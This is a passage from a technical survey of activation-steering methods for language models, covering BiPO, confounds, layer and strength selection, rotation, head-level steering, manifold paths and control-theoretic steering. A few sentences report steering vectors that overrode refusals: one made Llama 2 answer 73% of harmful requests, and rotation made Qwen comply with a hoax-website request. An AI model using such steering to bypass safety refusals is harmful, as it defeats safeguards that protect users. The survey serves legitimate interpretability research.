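σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far steering may move the model from its original behaviour. At v = 0, the target and opposite responses keep their original probabilities, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 1 and a new v triples the probability of the target response and halves that of the opposite one. The two Δ values then differ by log 3 + log 2, or 1.79, so σ gives 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15.

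The method is "bi-directional" because each training step either adds v and rewards the target response or subtracts v and rewards the opposite response, chosen at random with equal probability. This trains one vector to work at both positive and negative strengths, which a developer needs in order to adjust the behavior in either direction by changing α.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, Cao and colleagues got a wider range of personas from BiPO than from contrastive activation addition. The difference was largest for harmful requests. A BiPO vector made the model answer 73% of them, while the contrastive activation addition vector had no effect. Four persona vectors changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most half a point, but Cao and colleagues did not report results on that test for the vector that overrode refusals.

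### Confounds

A confound is an unintended difference between the two groups of texts, and it stays in the vector after subtraction. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the pairs for "age" contrast a young woman with an old man, steering toward old age also changes the person's gender. In text, the usual confounds are format, length and topic.

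Suppose every hint in the tutor's data is about maths and every full answer is about history. In two dimensions, let hinting shift an activation by (2, 0), and let the change from history to maths shift it by (3, 4). The difference of means contains both:

v = (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4)

To remove the topic, the developer needs its direction, which can come from texts that differ only in topic, such as full answers in maths and in history. Their difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of v and u is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2. Subtracting that much of u gives

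v′ = v − (v·u)u = (5, 4) − 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

This step is called projecting out the topic. The dot product of v′ and u is 0, so steering with v′ no longer moves activations along the topic direction. But the true hinting shift pointed partly along the topic direction, and the projection removed that part too, so v′ has length 1.6 instead of 2. Texts with balanced topics would have given (2, 0) without projection, so balancing the topics is better when possible.

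Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound like this. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The skewed set cut the score of a mean-based vector by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.85, so it mostly captured topic. Projecting out the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

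In practice, the confound may be unknown. The paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering, finds directions along which activations vary widely for the target concept but not for the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. The method scored 0.543 on the skewed data without any topic labels. In the paper's main tests, it beat six other steering methods on all three models, though a short prompt did better on AxBench.

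A steering vector can also be confounded by the answer itself. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that labelled every inference valid, even "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice". They built a vector from the model's successes minus its failures. Adding it raised accuracy to 100% on the kinds of problem the model had got wrong, but lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on rules the model had already mastered. The successes and failures had lined up with the two labels, so the vector mostly pushed the model toward the label "contradiction". A principal component had the same fault. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels within each group, or projecting out the directions that lead to the label words.

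Projection can also show which part of a vector produces its effect. Ye and colleagues took vectors from texts that included both prompt and answer, and projected out the direction they had found at execution boundaries. Success fell by 8 to 22 points. Much of the vectors' effect therefore came from capturing the model's preparation to act.

### Finding directions without labels

All these methods require someone to name the behaviour first. In 2024, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced MELBO, which searches for steering vectors without a named behaviour. It adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector so that it changes activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and a person reads the steered outputs to see what each one does.

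The vector's length needs tuning, since short vectors change nothing and long ones produce gibberish. At lengths in between, random vectors mostly reworded the usual answer, which suggests the search finds directions that later layers use. On a small Qwen base model, a search on one arithmetic prompt found a vector that made the model reason step by step, and accuracy on similar problems rose from 11% to 63%.

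The successor method, *Power Steering*, replaces the gradient descent with a linear approximation. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian, J, describes how changing the early layer's activations alters the later layer's. The most influential direction is the one that J stretches most. To find it, the method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J and then by J's transpose, rescaling each time. For example, if J triples a vector's first number and leaves the second unchanged, each round multiplies the first by 9 and the second by 1. Ignoring the rescaling, (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), which points almost entirely along the first axis. Finding 12 directions for one pair of layers takes about 15 forward passes, so a developer can search every pair in a model.

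On a newer Qwen base model, the best vector raised accuracy on the same kind of arithmetic from 6% to 90%, but lowered it on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared the methods on Qwen3 14B across seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. Both search methods steered the model more strongly than contrastive activation addition. On generated text, MELBO steered slightly more strongly than its successor, which needs less compute. In an earlier test on the same model, however, adding large multiples of the vectors found by search often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the contrastive vector never did.

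The search needs no labels, but choosing among the vectors it finds usually does. In that earlier test, the vectors used for comparison were chosen from 12 because they most shifted the answers to labelled questions. The method mostly changed format and style on stories and code. It works best where the model could plausibly take either of two actions, such as complying or refusing. Hinting or answering might be another such choice, but neither study tested it.

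## Choosing the layer and the strength

A developer with a steering vector still has to choose the layer at which to add it and the strength α. With a difference of means on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *TopoSteer* reports almost no effect at early layers, an improvement at layer 15, and results worse than no steering at other layers. Strength matters just as much. The disclaimer vector worked at α = 2 but broke every answer at α = 6. Reporting the best of many combinations overstates how well the vector works, so tuning and testing need separate data.

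### A procedure with a budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) sets out a procedure for choosing the layer and strength, and tries it on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5). Raj steers the models with contrastive activation addition and uses two-choice questions to test seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The steps are as follows.

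1. Split the behaviour's questions into three sets, for building the vector, for validation and for the final test. Raj split sycophancy 900, 300 and 300. Split each capability benchmark in two.
2. Add the vector at every layer in turn, with α = 1 and α = −1, and record the average probability of the target answer on the validation questions. Note the layer where the two results differ most.
3. Take the nine layers centred on that one and try α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Keep the layer with the largest total of two gains, the best one from positive steering and the best one from negative steering.
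4. At that layer, measure how each α changes accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday event continues). Set a budget, such as a loss of 3 percentage points, and reject any α whose lower confidence bound on any of the three benchmarks is worse than that. Of the values that remain, including α = 0, take the one with the largest effect in the wanted direction.
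5. Freeze the layer and α, then run them on the unused questions. The setting survives if the lower bound on its behavioural effect is above zero and the lower bound on all three benchmarks is still within the budget. If it fails, do not go back and pick another.

The fourth step uses the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, so it can reject a setting whose measured loss is within the budget. To get the bound, Raj resamples the benchmark's questions with replacement 10,000 times, recomputes the change in accuracy each time and takes a value near the bottom of the results. For example, if α = 1.5 lowers MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points and the lower bound is −3.4, the setting fails a 3-point budget. A very small budget can also reject harmless settings. If steering changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the average change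 is zero, but the lower bound is a little over 1 point below zero.

*AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that read images as well as text, also chooses the layers before tuning α. It compares layers on development data at α = 1 and α = −1. *TopoSteer* tries to choose layers without steered runs. It scores each layer by how the differences between contrastive activations are spread out, using activations already collected to build the vector.

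Raj's procedure picks the layer before measuring any damage. Steering at a neighbouring layer might have a slightly smaller effect but reduce accuracy much less, and the procedure would miss that layer.

The best layer also depends on the model. The procedure selected layers 11 to 16 in the two Llama models and Mistral, which have 32 layers each, but layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28. A developer who reused Llama's relative depth in Qwen would steer at too early a layer. The best layer varies less between behaviours, though in Llama 3.1 it ranged from layer 12 for short-sighted preference to layer 16 for sycophancy.

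### Relative strength

The same α can be a nudge at one layer and a shove at another, because activations have different lengths at different layers and in different models. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength:

η = |α| m / r

Here m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. (Raj first rescales the seven behaviours' vectors at each layer to their average length, so they share one m.) If m = 4 and r = 40, then α = 1.5 gives η = 0.15, so the push is 15% as long as a typical activation. At a deeper layer with m = 4 and r = 80, the same α gives only 0.075. To reach η = 0.20, the developer would need α = 2 at the first layer and α = 4 at the second.

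Since r is an average, the relative size of the push still varies between tokens. A push of length 6 is 30% of an activation with length 20 but 10% of one with length 60. Xenos and colleagues instead scale the push to a fixed fraction of each token's activation length, and try fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Relative strength also allows a fair comparison between depths. With η fixed at 0.20, Raj measured how much the other six behaviours changed when one was steered. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at six other depths. Most of the layers the procedure chose in Llama and Mistral are at or near 42%, so the layers where steering works best may also be the ones where it changes other behaviours most.

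### What survived on new data

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 cases at each budget. In some of them, no nonzero α both met the budget and improved the behaviour, so the procedure left the model unsteered.

| Budget | Cases with steering | Behaviour passed | Benchmarks passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
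| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings with a nonzero α, the rank correlation between gains on validation and test questions was 0.945. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points on validation questions and 12.4 on test questions.

Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the capability benchmarks. Some of these may be due to chance, because a setting that barely met the budget on one set of questions can easily miss it on another. Raj also attributes part of the low survival to cautious confidence bounds. The percentages leave out the cases without steering. As a share of all 56 cases, survival was 16% at 1 point, 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points, so a 3-point budget allowed far more steering than a 1-point budget, and a 5-point budget allowed only slightly more than that.

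### Three control directions

Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind.

- A random direction of the same length is the control that Maczan used for the disclaimer vector.
- A label-shuffled direction comes from the same pairs, but with the positive and negative texts swapped at random in about half of them. It tests whether the questions' topic and format are enough.
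- A direction matched on disruption is a random one, scaled until it changes next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector does.

The real vectors moved the target answer by 12.4 points on average, and each kind of control moved it by less than half a point. The effects of the label-shuffled directions varied the most, and in Llama 3.1 the real vector's effect exceeded the top of their range in only 53% of settings. Randomly swapping labels seldom cancels the real direction exactly, so a shuffled vector can keep some of it, and rescaling the vector to full length then magnifies what is left.

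### Losses outside the budget

A budget limits the loss only on the benchmarks it includes. Raj ran the settings chosen under a 3-point budget on two further tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by 6.6%, and rose more where η was larger. A developer building a maths tutor should include maths problems in the budget.

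Multiple-choice results also poorly predicted what the models wrote. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and another language model scored how strongly the answers showed that behaviour, from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

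Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering away from hallucination increased hallucination. In 12 cases, all with Llama 3.1, the steered model was still writing after 4,096 tokens, and Raj left those prompts out of the scores. No human checked the scoring, but the pattern is a good reason to use written answers when validating a mode such as hinting.

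MMLU scores can barely change even when steering makes a model's writing incoherent. In *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), steering toward personas such as "humorous" or "evil" made the text incoherent at high strengths, while MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. Checking only multiple-choice benchmarks would not have ruled out those settings.

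### Why too strong a push fails

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate two effects of steering. Preference is how much the model favours an answer with the target trait over a matched answer with the opposite trait. Utility is how likely the model is to give either of these sensible answers instead of something else. With P₊ and P₋ as the probabilities of the two answers,

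preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Preference is log 3, or 1.1, and utility is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.4. If strong steering changes them to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to −2.2, because 90% of the probability now goes to other text.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B while varying the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes. Preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

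Their explanation rests on the activation manifold, the curved region where a model's ordinary activations lie. Later layers learned to process activations from that region. Adding αv moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves it. They describe how well the later layers can still use the activation with a validity function:

D(α) = (1 + (α − a)² / L)^(−p)

The line meets the manifold at strength a. L is large when the steering direction runs along the manifold and small when it cuts across, and p controls how quickly validity decays. Positive and negative steering have separate values of all three. The two measurements then follow

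preference = (kα + c) D(α) + b

utility = u D(α) + b′

where k measures how well the vector lines up with the behaviour and the other letters are constants. Taking a = 0, L = 4, p = 1, k = 1, u = 3 and the remaining constants as 0 gives these values:

| α | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

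Raising α from 1 to 2 increases preference slightly but lowers utility a lot, and raising it further to 4 lowers both.

The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters and could fit many smooth shapes, so the close fit is weaker support than it appears. Xu and colleagues assume the manifold exists and do not measure how far steered activations are from it. They used the analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, which rewards preference while keeping both matched answers probable. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma, a vector trained this way scored 1.65 overall, compared with 1.06 for difference of means.

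*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows, without assuming a manifold, that an intermediate strength can work best. In its simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), where M is how strongly the contrastive data associates that token with the target, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and M values of 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1 the probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At α = 3 they are 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86. The middle token's probability rises and then falls, and the most strongly associated token becomes by far the most likely, which would make text repetitive. The middle token's probability peaks at a different α in each context, so no single strength is ideal for every prompt.

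### Rotating instead of adding

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, replace α with an angle. They choose a plane inside activation space, with one axis along the behaviour's direction and the other along the main way in which that direction varies between layers. They then turn the part of the activation that lies in the plane to a target angle θ and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h − h_P + |h_P| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

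h_P is the part of the activation in the plane, |h_P| is its length, and b₁ and b₂ are the plane's axes. Let h = (3, 4, 12), with the first two numbers in the plane. That part has length 5, so θ = 0° gives (5, 0, 12) and θ = 90° gives (0, 5, 12). The whole activation keeps its length of 13 in both cases. Vu and Nguyen apply this rotation before every attention and feed-forward block, so there is no layer to choose. A given angle sets the same direction in the plane whatever the activation's length.

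Rotating the activations by different angles produced a graded range of responses. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen 2.5 7B refused at 20°, hedged before partly complying at 100°, complied at 200°, and at 300° objected and offered a responsible alternative. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point toward the behaviour, mostly kept accuracy on six small benchmarks close to normal at every angle. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost accuracy between 160° and 280°. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so small losses could have gone unnoticed.

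Keeping the length constant may not be the best choice for a strong push. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested direction and length separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only an activation's direction recognised sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length performed close to chance. This supports the idea behind rotation, but length did affect whether the model could still write fluently.

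Geometry suggests why. Suppose an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to the behaviour's direction. Rotating it at constant length to a cosine similarity of 0.7 gives it a component of 7 along that direction, but shrinks the perpendicular component, which carries everything else, from 10 to 7.1. Addition reaches the same angle by adding 9.8 along the direction, which keeps the perpendicular component at 10 and increases the activation's length to 14.

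At this angle, increasing the rotated activation to 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target task by at most about 2.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva tried no multiplier above 1.2, so a larger one might do better. They rotated at one layer and did not use Vu and Nguyen's fixed plane, so the result is stronger evidence against keeping the length strictly constant than against Angular Steering as a whole.

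### Steering selected heads or single numbers

A push can also target only part of a layer. Each layer has attention heads, parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the residual stream mixes their outputs with everything else. Izawa and colleagues looked for the heads that produce a persona. They found the layer where the persona's direction in the residual stream turns sharply, then measured how much each head there contributes to that direction. The same three heads stood out for all six personas, in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B.

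They compared five places to steer, for both amplifying and suppressing personas, by the best average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or higher. Steering only the three heads was best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, where the three exceptions all involved amplifying a harmful trait. For the humorous persona on Qwen, steering the heads reached a score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. In two larger models, Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers, so locating them may take more work as models grow.

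*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUSteer, a method that changes single numbers within an activation. It checks how consistently each number is higher, or lower, in the positive half of a contrastive pair, and changes at most 100 of the most consistent ones. It multiplies each of these numbers instead of adding to it. If a number is higher in 90% of pairs and α = 0.5, AUSteer raises it by 45%, so 2.0 becomes 2.9.

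Feng and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, averaged over five commonsense and maths tests. For each model, the table shows the better of AUSteer's two versions, which slightly favours the method.

| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | AUSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 83.2% |

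Choosing the numbers at random gave only 79.1% on Gemma, so most of the gain depends on finding the right ones. In one head of Llama 2, changing a single number raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for steering the whole head. That number was the best of about 32 that Feng and colleagues tried, so some of its lead is probably luck.

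## Steering along a curved path

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off the activation manifold, the curved region where ordinary activations lie. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this by following a curved path. The clearest results are for concepts with a known order or cycle, such as days, months and quantities. One study tried a curved path on personas, which are closer to modes, but none of the studies below tested teaching styles.

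### Seven days on a circle

If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), neighbours are 51.4° apart. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The difference vector from Monday to Thursday is v = (−1.90, 0.43). Adding half of it (α = 0.5) moves Monday to (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre. This point does not clearly stand for any day, because the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.81 away and the farthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away. The point halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle is (0.22, 0.97), which is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

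Both routes end at Thursday when α = 1, so a developer who only wants to switch from one state to another can use the straight vector. The curve matters for stopping partway or changing gradually. It matters less for short moves. For example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, which is close to the circle.

### Manifold steering

Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a rough circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues used this arrangement to compare steering along straight and curved paths.

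1. Ask the model questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and record the activation at layer 28 of 32, just before the answer.
2. Use principal component analysis to compress each activation to 64 numbers, then average the activations that share a correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count toward Wednesday.
3. Fit a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, through the seven averages in calendar order and join its ends.
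4. Choose a start and an end, and mark 50 points along the curve between them.
5. For each of 16 questions, put the 50 points into the model one at a time in place of its own activation. Record the probability of each day, and of all other tokens together, and average over the questions.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the averages at the start and end, u₀ and u₁ their positions along the curve, and s(u) the activation at position u. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two paths are

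straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

On the curved path from Monday to Friday, the most likely answer changes from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. On the straight path, probability jumps between days that are not neighbours. In the middle of that path, as Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* illustrates, some of it goes to words that are not days at all. (Goodfire is the interpretability company where much of this work took place.)

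To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the model's unsteered output probabilities for each answer and fitted a second curve through those averages. They then measured how far the steered outputs strayed from this curve of natural outputs. The distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is

d = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

Suppose a natural output gives Wednesday a probability of 0.9 and Thursday 0.1, while a steered one gives Wednesday 0.4, Thursday 0.1 and other words the remaining 0.5. The sum is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the distance is 0.36. Identical outputs have a distance of 0. The first two columns of numbers below give this distance accumulated along the path, so lower is better.

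| Task | Distance, curved path | Distance, straight path | Reverse fit, path found | Reverse fit, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path stays 2.6 to 3.0 times closer to natural outputs. Letters and ages form a sequence, not a cycle, so the path does not have to be a circle.

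The last two columns come from the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path along the curve of natural outputs, such as Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce each output on it. The search did not use the curve fitted to activations, but the path it found resembled that curve. The fit is an R² value, which is 1 when the path lies exactly on the curve. The fit is good for three tasks but only partial for ages.

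They also tested a two-dimensional case. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk across it, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. They fitted a curved surface to the activations instead of a line. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the predicted row and hardly affected the column, so a curved surface can provide two separate controls.

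### Whether anything lies between the days

The smooth change from day to day depends on steering near the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the intervention in the same model from layer 28 to layer 2. Moving along the curve then had little effect near each day, but the output changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, and found seven low points, one at each day. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

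If the circle were continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, perhaps the time of day. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's activation toward a neighbouring day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues steered halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the same distance along a direction for early versus late, which lies outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

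In uncertain sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations also stayed out of the gaps between days. They stayed in line with one of the two days and moved toward the centre as the sentence became less certain. Activations for evenly split sentences were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than those for firm statements. The inside of the circle therefore has some use, which a picture of seven points leaves out.

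The steering test on time of day is the most direct evidence against a continuous circle. The sensitivity result is harder to interpret because part of it comes from the weekday words themselves, and researchers do not fully understand what causes regions of low sensitivity. Days are also naturally separate, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. But *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also supports the case against a continuous circle. It describes natural activations as sitting in basins where later layers correct small errors. A steering method designed to move activations between basins, with no strength to tune, beat fixed-strength steering between English and Chinese.

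The curve from Monday to Thursday is still useful for steering because it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but the points between one day and the next are not meaningful settings.

### Steering a belief about numbers

Quantities are a better test of a continuous path. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The prompt never stated the mean or standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean), so the model had to infer both. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution.

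Sarfati and colleagues recorded activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and found that the activations formed a curve. They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to 500. Steering with the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 brought the output's mean to 500 but made its standard deviation much too large. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

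A developer who checks only the mean can miss errors in the rest of the distribution. For example, if half the numbers come from a distribution centered on 300 and half from one centered on 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, the overall mean is 500 but the overall standard deviation is 224.

The spread can also widen naturally, as the model becomes less certain when new evidence changes its estimate. When the list itself switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path is still a poor way to change the mean alone, because it changes the spread too.

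The same paper steers with classifiers instead of averaged activations. It trains one classifier for each value of the mean and follows the gradual change in their directions. This method kept the spread steady too, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Finding a path without labelled averages

Manifold steering needs a label for every prompt, the order of the averages, and a decision about whether the curve should close. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids all three by learning a new measure of distance and then finding the shortest path under it, called a geodesic. Under ordinary distance the shortest path is a straight line, but if the new measure makes crossing the middle of the circle longer than going around, the shortest path bends.

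The method uses a small network, an encoder, to convert each activation into a shorter list of numbers. The encoder is trained so that the distance between two lists matches the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two activations. To find a steering path, an optimiser starts with a chain of points between two activations and moves the points to make the chain as short as possible, measuring length by the distances between the encoder's lists. A developer must list the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but does not have to label any prompts.

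On the four tasks from manifold steering, the learned paths stayed closer to natural outputs than either the straight path or the fitted curve on weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but did worse on letters and ages. At the destination, they gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better of the other two methods did. Oozeer and colleagues point out that this second comparison is uneven, because their method replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation while the others replace only the 64-number part. The weekday result comes from only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings.

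An encoder trained on distances between activations, without using the outputs, had almost no effect on steering, so the method depends on comparing outputs over a short list of answers. Hinting has no such list, since a hint can start with almost any word.

### Learning a flow

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, drop the list of answers as well. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), trains one network that takes a written description of a concept and calculates how to move each token's activation. It moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction after each one:

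h_next = h + (T / N) · velocity(h, time, concept)

N is the number of steps, usually 3, and T sets the steering strength. Suppose T = 3, N = 3 and the activation starts at (0, 0). If the three velocities are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), the activation moves to (1, 0), then (1.5, 0.5), then (1.5, 1.5). A single step of size 3 with the first velocity would move it to (3, 0). If the velocity never changed, the result would be h + Tv, which is ordinary steering with α = T.

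For each of about 16,000 concepts, FLAS trains on requests paired with answers that show the concept, and learns to make those answers likely. It needs no contrastive pairs. These are its AxBench scores at T = 2, for concepts it trained on and for new ones.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, new | 9B, seen | 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
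| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

FLAS clearly beats the prompt on the smaller model. On the larger one, its lead of 0.022 on 100 new concepts is too small to show that it is better. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompt's scores come from earlier papers, and Jin and colleagues had to draw their own set of new concepts since AxBench's list is not public. AxBench also leaves out most of the side effects that SteerScope measures. In SteerScope, every activation method that expressed a concept more strongly than the prompt did also caused more damage.

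The path bends. In a version with ten steps, the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the later ones, with cosine similarities below 0.25, while the later steps mostly pointed the same way. The direction of movement also differed between tokens, with an average similarity of 0.29. A fixed vector would move every token in the same direction, giving a similarity of 1.

But the bend explains only part of the improvement. With one step, which is a straight push, FLAS scored 0.837 on new concepts with the 2B model. Two steps raised this to 0.970 and three to 1.015, while ten added almost nothing more. Even the straight version beat the prompt and scored far above difference of means, which reached 0.178 on seen concepts. Most of the advantage over a fixed vector therefore seems to come from adapting the push to the token and the request. The training doesn't reward staying near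 ordinary activations, so the bend need not follow the kind of curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted.

However, each model needs its own FLAS network, with 98 million trained parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B one. FLAS also had to be trained on many concepts, somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500, before it outperformed prompting.

### Planning pushes across layers

A push can also change direction from layer to layer. Later layers may amplify or shrink a push made at an earlier layer, so the best place to push depends on how the later layers change it. Suppose the next layer doubles any push it receives, and the goal is to raise some feature by 4. This takes a push of 4 after that layer or a push of 2 before it. A push of 1.6 before and 0.8 after also works, since 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4. The sums of the squared pushes for these three options are 16, 4 and 3.2, so splitting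 the push disturbs the model least by this measure.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, make this calculation for every layer. They approximate each layer by a matrix and apply the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering that balances missing the target against pushing too hard. The push at a given layer is

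u = (β − v·h) K v

v is the difference of means at that layer, rescaled to length 1, and v·h is how far the activation already reaches along it. β is the target for that reach, and K is a matrix that accounts for the effects on later layers. If the target is 5 and the activation reaches 3, the push is proportional to 2. If the activation already reaches 5, there is no push, whereas a fixed α would push equally hard in both cases. Each layer's matrix is similar enough across prompts that K needs calculating only once.

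Skifstad and colleagues used the method, A-LQR, to make models less toxic and, in a separate test, more truthful. Each cell shows the result without steering and then with it. Perplexity was measured in the toxicity test and MMLU in the truthfulness test. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Truthfulness score | MMLU |
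|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% → 0.2% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3% → 0.1% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
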